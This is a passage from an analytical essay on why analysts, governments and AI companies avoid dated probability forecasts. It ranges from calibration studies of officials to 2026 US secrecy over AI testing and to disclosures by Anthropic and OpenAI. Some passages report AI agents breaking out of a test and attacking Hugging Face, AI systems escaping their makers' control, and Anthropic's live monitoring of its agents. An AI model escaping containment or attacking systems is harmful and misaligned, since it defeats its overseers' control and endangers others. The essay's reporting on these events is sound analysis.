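The same researchers then asked the War College officials and another online group to make estimates themselves. Most of the 35 questions concerned facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts. Some participants answered in percentages and others chose from seven verbal terms. The researchers converted both kinds of answer to a common set of values so they could compare the answers fairly.

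Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words. Under other scoring methods, the gap ranged from 6% to 17%. The officials who used percentages did worse because they were too certain. Their estimates were 26 percentage points away from 50% on average, compared with 19 points for verbal estimates. The problem was concentrated among the weakest estimators, and the researchers found no significant difference between words and numbers in the better-scoring half of participants.

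This is compatible with the tournament result. Rounding a good forecaster's percentages loses information, but an unpractised person asked for a percentage may give an overconfident one. An agency would benefit from more precise percentages only if it developed good forecasters.

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. When these officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Answering 50% to every question would have earned a Brier score, a measure of error, of 0.250, and 68% of the officials did worse than that. 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain in every answer.

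Before the survey, some officials spent an average of two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. They scored an average of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who did not do the reading (lower is better). This is an impressive improvement for two minutes of reading, but even these officials would on average have done better by answering 50% to every question. It is also unclear whether the improvement lasted, because each official took only one survey.

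The officials were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Banning percentages would therefore leave much of the overconfidence in place and make it harder to detect.

They also tended to overestimate the chance that the statement they were shown was true. The researcher asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Across 280 questions with opposite versions like these, the two average answers added up to 110% instead of about 100%. Someone who asks only "what is the chance that AI will automate AI research by 2028?" may get an inflated answer for the same reason. Asking other forecasters for the chance that it won't would reveal the bias.

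These were quick, intuitive answers to a survey, and an agency's finished work can look quite different. Friedman cites an analysis by Mandel and Barnes of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts, which found that the analysts had been underconfident. Review by colleagues and managers may correct, or even overcorrect, individual overconfidence.

### Who gets the blame

Analysts may also avoid numbers because a number is easier to hold against them than a vague phrase, which may be the reason they are least willing to admit. An analyst who uses a vague phrase can decide what it meant once the outcome is known, a practice researchers call "elastic redefinition". If Castro had fallen, Gray could have said that he gave the plan a fair chance. When the invasion failed, he could say that he had meant "not too good". If he had written "30%", he could have said only that he thought failure was more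 likely.

Analysts may have legitimate reasons to avoid giving numbers. Even a well-calibrated analyst may face criticism when something they gave a 30% chance happens, and analysts who lose their readers' trust become less useful, whether or not they deserved to lose it. Friedman notes that US agencies have traditionally resisted gathering systematic data on their own accuracy for fear that this would expose analysts to excessive criticism.

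In *War and Chance*, Friedman replies that the opposite may be true, because critics can also reinterpret a vague phrase. Kennedy did this after the Bay of Pigs when he complained that the chiefs "had just sat there nodding, saying it would work", which would have been much harder to claim if their report had contained the 30%. The chiefs' wording let both them and the president reinterpret their advice, and the president had more influence over how people remembered it.

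Before the 2003 Iraq war, the 2002 intelligence estimate introduced claims about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons with "we assess" and "we judge", which gave readers very little idea of how likely the claims were to be true. Critics later attacked that wording as well as the conclusions. According to the National Intelligence University, the Iraq estimate and the 9/11 attacks prompted Congress in 2004 to require evaluators to check whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty. By Heard's summary, Friedman's review of intelligence failures suggests that analysts are blamed as often for neglecting uncertainty as for giving specific estimates.

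That would mean vague wording doesn't reliably protect analysts from blame, but famous failures are a poor sample for judging how often it does. If a vague phrase saves an analyst from criticism, there is no scandal or inquiry for a historian to study. Heard adds that policymakers remember their own part in events favourably, so a president's complaint that nobody warned him is weak evidence of what better wording would have achieved.

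Experiments avoid the selection problem but are less realistic. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark told 291 people about an erupting volcano. Some participants read an expert's forecast that lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 kilometres, some read that there was a "20% likelihood" of this, and others read both expressions together. The lava then travelled further. The expert lost credibility in every version, but lost least with the number alone and most with the word alone. Adding "20% likelihood" in brackets after "unlikely" did not protect the expert's credibility as well as giving only the number. In further experiments, ranges such as 10–30% protected it about as well as single figures did, so forecasters who fear false precision can give a range and keep the benefit.

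Jenkins and colleagues studied forecasts that seemed wrong afterwards. Collins and Mandel studied both these and forecasts that seemed right, in two experiments with 258 and 601 people. A financial adviser described a large rise in a share price as "unlikely" or "likely", or gave a corresponding percentage. Participants imagined investing, or not, based on the forecast and then learned what happened to the share price.

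| Adviser's forecast | What happened | Which format earned more credibility |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely", or 20–25% | The share rose | The number |
| "Unlikely", or 20–25% | The share fell | The word |
| "Likely", or 70–75% | Either | No clear difference |

Collins and Mandel argue that people judge the advice they think they received. "Unlikely to rise" sounds like advice not to buy, while "a 25% chance of rising" draws attention to the possible rise, so the advice is less clear. People give an adviser more credit for a clear recommendation when it works out and more blame when it doesn't. Once Collins and Mandel took this into account, the forecast's numerical accuracy had almost no further bearing on the adviser's credibility.

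An analyst who cared only about reputation might therefore prefer words for low probabilities. In the larger experiment, analysts who used a number had an advantage of about 0.8 standard deviations after a miss, while those who used a word had an advantage of about 0.46 after a success. By a rough calculation, a well-calibrated analyst who gives a 25% chance would gain about 0.20 on average from using the number (0.25 × 0.80) and lose about 0.35 (0.75 × 0.46), so "unlikely" would be better for the analyst's reputation.

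The calculation assumes that all outcomes are equally memorable, which is clearly wrong for forecasts of disasters. Few people will remember that an analyst correctly called an AI catastrophe "unlikely" in a year when nothing happened, but an inquiry would certainly find the word if the catastrophe occurred. Having given a number should help the analyst in that case. If a forecaster thinks a dangerous capability is likely and it fails to arrive, these experiments give no reason to expect either a number or a word to soften the criticism. The participants were also members of the public judging imaginary experts, and a minister looking for someone to blame may be less forgiving of a number than they were.

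### Which fears survive

Tests have contradicted the claim that percentages about world politics add no real information, at least for forecasts a few months ahead, and the claim that they push officials into rash action. The fear of overconfidence has better support, but officials are also overconfident when they use words, so it is a better reason to train them and check their estimates than to ban numbers. If an agency says it is vague to avoid overconfidence, but neither trains its officials nor checks their estimates, people may suspect it has another reason.

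Fear of blame is harder to dismiss. Vague wording has failed to protect analysts in some of the best-known cases, but it can help them in ordinary ones, and believing that it works is enough reason for an analyst to prefer it. It is unclear how many analysts act on that belief. After speaking with hundreds of practitioners, Friedman came to think that most are trying to be rigorous, and that those who avoid probabilities out of self-interest are mainly pundits and people at the highest levels of government.

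## Why government leaders may prefer not to be told

Even if analysts stopped worrying about blame and put a number on every estimate, presidents and ministers would have their own reasons for not wanting to read those numbers.

*The Limits of Intelligence* (Wilson Quarterly, 2010) summarises an argument by Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, that leaders may prefer not to be told because of what they need in order to govern. A president has to sell policies to the public and wants the intelligence agencies' support because the public trusts them. Presidents also have to live with decisions that lead to deaths, which is easier if they believe the chosen policy is better than the alternatives in every respect. An honest estimate usually shows that it isn't. Jervis does not put this down to vanity alone, since a leader's doubts can spread to the people carrying out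 the policy and ruin it before it starts.

Leaders may not welcome even good news. The CIA told President Johnson that losing South Vietnam would not cause other countries to fall to communism. Johnson had justified the war by saying that it would, so the news undermined his policy. Similarly, a government that has justified huge spending by saying that dangerous AI is close would dislike a forecast that it is far off. An early forecast would be unwelcome to a government that has justified light regulation by saying that the danger is distant.

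Leaders also dismiss correct warnings. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, blamed major intelligence failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, and only secondarily on analysts who missed relevant facts. But dismissing a warning can be an understandable response to earlier false alarms. Israel's commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had expected one in May and lost credibility when it did not come. When he was right in October, he could not persuade his colleagues.

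Betts also repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues predicted war and he denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he reputedly said. Despite that record, his forecast would have been useless to anyone deciding whether to prepare for war, because it never changed.

Forecasters of dangerous AI face the same difficulty. Even if they correctly put the chance of some disaster at 20% a year, there is about an even chance that nothing happens for three years (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), and by then a minister may have stopped listening. A warning that works can also look like a false alarm, because an attacker who has lost the advantage of surprise may call off the attack.

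Leaders sometimes risk a scandal by pressing analysts to change an estimate, even though they could easily ignore it. Rovner (2008) argues in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* that they do this when they have publicly committed themselves to a controversial policy and need to persuade others. Intelligence is unusually persuasive because the agencies have access to secret information. The pressure may be a threat or a reward, or only a hint about which answer would be welcome.

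Rovner tested this explanation on pairs of cases. The Johnson administration first ignored intelligence on Vietnam and later pressed for intelligence that supported its policy. Johnson's personality cannot easily explain that change, because he was president throughout. Across the cases, which include the American and British governments before the 2003 Iraq war, domestic politics explained the pressure better than personalities or how the agencies were organised.

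On this account, leaders want certainty when it supports them, much as company managers give narrower forecasts when the news suits their trading plans. Rovner describes policymakers who push analysts for unambiguous findings when the evidence is unclear. A government would be more likely to ignore an unwelcome forecast before it has committed itself on AI, and more likely to pressure the forecaster afterwards. Outsiders have reason to be cautious about alleging either. Jervis points out that a leader who demands a different answer can look just like one who is checking the work carefully, and he suspects that observers often decide which it is according to whose policy they prefer.

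### The 2007 estimate on Iran

In December 2007 the US government published the main findings of *Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, a National Intelligence Estimate (a joint assessment by the intelligence agencies). In 2005 the agencies had judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. They now judged, also with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted the programme by mid-2007. They also thought that Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons.

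The agencies also estimated that Iran would probably be able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015. They said the earliest possible date was late 2009, but considered this very unlikely.

In a footnote, the agencies defined "nuclear weapons program" as designing and building the weapon itself, along with any secret work on uranium. This excluded the enrichment that Iran was carrying out openly, although producing the material is usually the hardest part of making a bomb. A reader could therefore learn from the first sentence that the programme had stopped, and miss that Iran was still making progress on the slowest step.

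President George W. Bush responded the next day that Iran had been dangerous, was dangerous and would be dangerous if it learned how to make a nuclear weapon. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, declared victory. In the memoir *Decision Points* (2010), Bush wrote that the estimate had undermined diplomacy and tied his hands militarily. He asked how he could have explained bombing the nuclear facilities of a country that his own agencies said had no active weapons programme.

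Bush still had the legal and military means to order an attack, but he said the estimate left him unable to justify one. The estimate may not have changed what happened, since the United States was already fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan and Bush might not have attacked Iran anyway. It also did not completely undermine diplomacy, as the UN Security Council tightened its sanctions in March 2008. Bush also had an interest in blaming analysts for a problem he left to his successor.

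The finding on Iran made it harder to justify acting, while a forecast of dangerous AI would make it harder to justify doing nothing. In both cases, the leader's difficulty comes mostly from publication. If the estimate had stayed secret, Bush would have known just as much and been freer to disagree with it. He wrote that he reluctantly released the findings because he expected them to leak. A leader may therefore be eager to know something and also want nobody else to know it, which is a different motive from preferring ignorance and leads to different behaviour.

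### Choosing not to know

Some people prefer ignorance even when they could learn the truth for free. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) showed this with a laboratory experiment in which one player chose between two ways of paying themselves and a stranger. In the basic version, the player knew that option A paid them $6 and the stranger $1, while option B paid each of them $5. Of 19 players, 74% chose B.

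In another version, players still knew their own payoffs but not the stranger's. A coin toss had decided which of these columns applied:

| Option | Player gets | Stranger gets (conflict) | Stranger gets (no conflict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Players could click a button to find out for free which column applied. Of 32 players, 44% did not click. In the 16 games where the payoffs were the same as in the basic version, only 38% chose B, the generous option. That was about half the share who chose it in the basic version, even though one click would have shown these players that they faced the same payoffs.

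These samples are small, but the result has held up in later experiments. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) pooled experiments with more than 6,000 participants and found that about 40% avoided the information, and that generous choices fell by about 16 percentage points when people could avoid it. Some of this avoidance may be inattention. In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (Grossman, 2014), only about a quarter of players stayed ignorant when they had to choose explicitly between knowing and not knowing, and almost none did when staying ignorant took a click.

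The experiments show that people who would behave well if they knew the consequences may avoid learning them, and then behave worse. An official who would restrict a dangerous AI system after reading a clear forecast might likewise avoid asking for one.

We can't tell from these experiments how many officials avoid information. The players chose for themselves, in private, with a few dollars at stake. Officials have staff who send them information they never requested, and they may later face an inquiry where "I didn't ask" is a poor defence. Players who clicked also learned the exact truth, which a forecast of AI capabilities can't provide, so an official who ignores a forecast may simply think it is worthless. Turning down free and reliable information, such as the results of tests on existing models, would be stronger evidence that an official prefers not to know.

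### An official who asked for the odds

Paul Wolfowitz, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy from 1989 to 1993, complained that analysts conveyed too little uncertainty. "On a good day, you deal with 60-40 odds," he told Davis, a former CIA analyst, who quotes him in *The Challenge of Managing Uncertainty*. Wolfowitz thought a serious policymaker could not ignore even a 10% chance of something that would greatly affect US security. He disliked compromise wording that hid disagreements between analysts. He preferred papers that set out two strongly argued positions with the evidence for each, but found them "far too rare".

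He also acted on this view. In 1977 he was studying how the United States would defend its interests in the Persian Gulf, including against an Iraqi attack on Kuwait or Saudi Arabia. He expected analysts to dismiss such an attack as unlikely, so he had a staff member write a history of earlier threats in the region instead. In 1989 he argued again for planning against Iraq, although he did not think the threat was immediate. The Pentagon updated its plans for sending forces quickly, and Iraq invaded Kuwait the following year. Planning made sense under the cost-loss rule because an attack, though unlikely, would have caused a large loss, and the plans took few resources to prepare.

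So some senior officials do want explicit uncertainty, but the uncertainty Wolfowitz asked for tended to help his side of the argument. In 1976 he had served on Team B, a group of outside experts who challenged the agencies' view of Soviet nuclear strategy and reached more alarming conclusions. Davis reports that Wolfowitz thought the exercise made analysts less casual about uncertainty. Rovner counts it as a case of politicised intelligence. As deputy defence secretary, Wolfowitz later became a leading advocate of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Bush administration justified with intelligence that proved badly wrong.

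Wolfowitz also objected to analysts "prematurely limiting the options on the table". He wanted them to take bad news to a policymaker's staff first and give it time to sink in. He thought reading it in *The Washington Post* was about the worst way for a policymaker to find out. The Iran estimate was a disaster by that standard, even though the agencies had stated their confidence in every main finding. His example suggests that leaders can tolerate probabilities better than public conclusions that rule out what they want to do.

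Wolfowitz also complained that an analyst's prediction was of little value without the evidence behind it. An official who ignores a bare forecast of "30% by 2028" may be making the same reasonable objection rather than avoiding the information.

### What the US government asked to know about AI

American policy in 2026 offers a test of these motives, because the government demanded more information about AI while publishing less.

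On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to develop secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

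A government that wanted to stay ignorant would probably not have set this up. Later in June, officials also acted on their concerns by asking OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. But the order covers only tests of hacking ability in models that exist or are under development, and it does not call for forecasts of when more dangerous capabilities will arrive.

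Meanwhile, the public began to learn less about the government's tests of AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department unit, had been running these tests and publishing the results. In June, Gizmodo relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. The Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre resume publishing, in a letter released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He noted that the centre had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

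Budd's example suggests that officials were not only hiding bad news, because a general pause would also have stopped reports that Chinese models were less secure, which were good publicity for American ones. Security explains part of the silence, since a detailed account of what a model can break into might help attackers, but it does not explain why the centre could safely publish such reports before June. A bureaucratic dispute may also have contributed, since Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models.

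The centre has since become weaker. By November it had no permanent director and was reporting informally to a White House office, according to former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared the White House might alter or mute its findings to please the industry, while others hoped being closer to the president would bring it money and influence. The centre still does some work in public. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about how to measure the help AI gives its users, as announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI.) However, the draft covers methods and doesn't report what any particular model can do.

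### The framework the White House would not release

By August the administration had finished the voluntary testing framework that the order called for, but decided not to publish it. *Scoop* (2026), an Axios report, cited sources briefed on the document who said it applied to closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either term. An official told The Next Web that the tests and the threshold were classified but the framework itself was not. The official added that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor reported that some in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

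The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing, without outside oversight, which companies could release their products. Later that month the government reached an agreement with the group but then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

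The government's letter of 30 October listed 30 records, all of which it withheld in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes them, and the case for secrecy is much better for some than for others:

| Records withheld | Grounds include | How well security or routine practice explains it |
|---|---|---|
| 28 messages to AI companies naming partners cleared for early access | National security, confidential business information | Well: the names come from customer lists, and the partners could become targets |
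| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority | Confidential advice to the president and between officials and lawyers | Fairly well: governments often protect such advice |
| The seven-page framework | National security, confidential advice | Poorly, unless it contains details that the August official left out |

An official said in August that the framework was unclassified. In October the government argued that releasing the withheld material could cause "grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified the framework in the meantime, or found something sensitive in it. Even then, they could probably have published a version without the sensitive details, yet the letter said no part of any record could be separated and released.

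A wish to avoid being held to account fits the refusal better than disagreement about AI risk or a wish to remain ignorant. Officials who thought the risk imaginary would not have needed a framework. If outsiders do not know the threshold, they cannot show that a model crossed it and that the government let the company release it anyway. Secrecy also leaves officials free to treat one company more strictly than another. There is no direct evidence that either motive drove the decision, and a habitually secretive administration might have done the same without thinking about thresholds.

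### The president's changing statements

President Trump's remarks about AI risk also changed over the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Later that month he asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABC News. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that in October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", to be led by Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice-president and the treasury secretary among its members. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters. Later that month he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

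The statements are not strictly contradictory and need not be evasive. Someone can think that human extinction is a fantasy, that hacking is a real danger and that companies should deal with it themselves. Trump may also have changed his mind, since his request for self-policing followed alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. Or he may have been telling different audiences what they wanted to hear.

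He could do any of these things more easily because he never said which risk he meant or how likely he thought it was. Any politician who is vague gains this freedom, whether or not they seek it.

The president has shown some sign of wanting to know more. The White House said in a statement reported by ABC News that he had commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers. If the council gives dates and probabilities and the White House publishes them, that will be good evidence that he isn't avoiding forecasts. If the report is vague, it will be hard to tell whether he wanted it that way or the advisers couldn't agree.

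### When neither side gains by disclosing

A government might publish little even if it isn't trying to avoid blame. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026), a study of AI use in diplomacy and security, found that governments and their AI suppliers both have weak incentives to disclose information. States don't want rivals to know which tasks they give to AI or how they judge its performance, and they dislike admitting mistakes. The suppliers have contracts and reputations to protect. As a result, outsiders know less about the most important uses of AI in this field than about any others.

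Their argument concerns AI that governments use themselves, so it applies only loosely to forecasts. But test results on powerful models raise a similar problem. A government that publishes an alarming result invites demands for action and may annoy a company whose cooperation is voluntary. The company has its own reasons to keep quiet, so both can stay silent without either asking the other to. Security is a real reason for silence, which also makes it a convenient excuse, because outsiders cannot check a claim that publication would be dangerous.

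Leaders who avoid a forecast to keep their options open may lose them anyway. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists ways in which governments could become unable to restrain AI. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors could find, but a small cluster can run the finished model. Once a company has released a dangerous model, recalling every copy is almost impossible. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, and others would dispute how soon any of this will happen. Still, a government that avoids forecasts could lose the option of restraining AI without noticing, whereas Bush knew that the Iran estimate had taken away an option and could complain about it.

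## What AI companies risk by publishing a date

Governments rely on AI companies for much of what they know about unreleased models. The companies publish some dates, but some suspect that they give dates for their achievements while staying vague about the dangers.

OpenAI fits this description fairly well. In October 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that AI would do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, which The Information called a "very specific prediction". In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI said it had met the first target and was making strong progress towards the second. It also admitted that it did not yet know how to get safely all the way to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors, and gave no date for solving that problem.

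The table compares some prominent statements made or reported since 2025. It is a selection, not a systematic sample.

| Speaker | Event | Date | Probability | Action attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Achievements** | | | | |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "Expect" | Policy advice to the government |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | By September 2025 | None | None |
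| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated research intern | September 2026 | None | None |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None | None |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, 2025 | Automated AI researcher | "A few years away" | None | None |
| **Dangers** | | | | |
| Amodei, reported October 2026 | AI destroys humanity | None | 10–25% | None |
| Anthropic, *When AI builds itself* | Recursive self-improvement | "Sooner than most institutions are prepared for" | "Could" | None |
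| OpenAI, September 2026 | Work that poses an unacceptable safety risk | None | None | Slow or stop |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI agents able to take over the internet | 6–12 months | "Could" | Outside evaluators |
| Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | None | "Could" | None |

Four of the five achievements have a usable date, compared with one of the five dangers. No statement includes both a date and a numerical probability, so an official with a 15% cut-off could not use any of them to decide what to do.

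Companies give dates for products but not for attacks partly because their own staff build the products, while attacks also depend on criminals and on how well victims defend themselves. This explanation is weaker for dangerous capabilities, which companies build on the same schedule as useful ones. OpenAI's automated researcher closely resembles the milestone that worries forecasters most. OpenAI has given a date for building the system, but not a date by which it expects to be able to control the system.

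A dated goal can also be easier to meet than it looks. As Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out, OpenAI set and defined the goal, took the measurements and graded the result. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's own figures, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Amodei's forecast about code left less room for interpretation. It did not come true on time, and sceptics still hold it against him.

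The clearest exception to the pattern is an essay that Amodei published on 12 September 2026. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, reports that Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Amodei gave both a timeframe for the danger and a response to it, but his forecast will be hard to check, because if no swarm has taken over the internet by September 2027, he can still say that one could have.

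In March 2025, Anthropic expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it could be one to two years away or "considerably further out". Wording that gets vaguer as a decision approaches can be a sign of strategic vagueness. But Amodei had already given the same caveat in a 2024 essay, so the confident forecast in between may have been the exception.

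### Hiding the evidence but not the conclusion

A detailed forecast can help competitors by revealing what its author has seen. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which led the AI Futures Project to shorten its timelines in November, shows how much a company may withhold for this reason. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

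According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk.

The evidence that remained public supports a wide range of estimates of the acceleration. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR settled on about two, partly because of evidence that readers cannot see. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also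 redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. An outsider would need that analysis to judge how long the acceleration can last, and therefore to forecast any dates.

Anthropic let METR publish the alarming conclusion but removed the support for it, so a wish to avoid alarm does not explain these redactions well. Anthropic has also withheld evidence for a reassuring claim. After its models' abilities jumped in the spring, it said that human researchers, not AI, were responsible for the gains it could identify, and that this was the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public.

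Competition is a good reason to keep training methods and unpublished results secret, but a weaker reason to keep a date secret. A rival would learn almost nothing about how to build the system from a forecast like "30% by 2028", though it might hurry in response.

The assessment also showed that Anthropic makes private forecasts, since METR listed forecasts of a future model's metrics among the material it saw. In disclosure theory, silence is suspicious only if listeners know that the sender has something to disclose, and they now know this about Anthropic. The forecasts may cover only things like test scores, so they do not prove that Anthropic has a private estimate of when any danger will arrive.

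One comparison between public and private wording looks more like strategic vagueness. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

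The public wording was accurate as a best guess, but readers could not tell that the estimate was so close to two, or that Anthropic was unsure whether it was above or below that number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Still, Anthropic showed METR the private version and did not stop the difference between the versions from becoming public, which suggests the company was not determined to hide it.

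### Measurements without a forecast

Anthropic had already published sensitive information about itself on 17 September. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic wanted to minimise the gap between what leading AI companies know and what the public knows, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

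To measure automation, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Its Claude model then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the role of AI on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. The results appear in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report:

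| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Research work led by Claude, February 2026 | Under 1% |
| Research work led by Claude, August 2026 | About 26% |
| Research work in which Claude at least collaborated, August 2026 | Over 90% |
| Research work that Claude did with full autonomy, August 2026 | None |
| Agent actions blocked by live monitoring, August 2026 | About 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts flagged for a further check each week | About 100,000 |
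| Flagged transcripts passed to a person each week | About 50 |

A company that simply wanted secrecy would probably not have published these figures. A jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is alarming, and so is the small number of transcripts that people review. Outsiders have reason to be careful with the numbers because Claude graded its own role, but Anthropic described its method in enough detail for others to criticise or copy it.

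Anthropic did not add a forecast, but others soon did. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from its data and suggested that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. Anthropic had given the public most of what people needed to estimate a date, but did not have to defend one itself. This might be a way to avoid accountability, but measurements are also easier to verify than a company's forecast, and they let outsiders disagree about where the trend is going.

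### Why a prospectus has no dates

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei gave his warning in September. It had announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted draft registration documents (Anthropic, 2026), and it published the prospectus on 26 October.

Anthropic's IPO filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic warned that AI could threaten humanity, and that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned that the whole insurance industry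 might be unable to cover a catastrophe. None of the warnings that Nolan and Ortutay quote has a date or a numerical probability, although Amodei had offered a date the month before and has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

Securities law is a likely reason for AI companies to avoid publishing a date. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors usually cannot win damages over a company's mistaken forecast if the company identified it as a forecast and included meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection. A company that goes public is also liable for materially false statements in its registration documents, even if it made them in good faith. The company may have to defend in court how it arrived at a forecast that proves wrong, although an honest forecast is not a false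 statement merely because events turn out differently.

Companies going public usually leave out revenue forecasts for the same reason, so the lack of dates in the prospectus is poor evidence that Anthropic treats bad news differently from good news. In the study of company earnings forecasts, by contrast, managers were vaguer about whichever news did not suit them.

A company also takes a legal risk if it is vague about things that have already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a lawsuit alleging that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had presented a data-security failure as a possibility after executives knew it had occurred. An AI company takes a similar risk if it writes that its models "could" escape its control when they already have.

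Since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the safe harbour can protect its new forecasts against private lawsuits, though not against government action. It mainly covers forecasts about a company's finances, plans and products, so it may not cover a prediction about what hackers will do with AI. If Anthropic starts publishing revenue forecasts but still gives no dates for dangerous capabilities, securities law will be a less convincing explanation for leaving them out.

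### A written forecast in court

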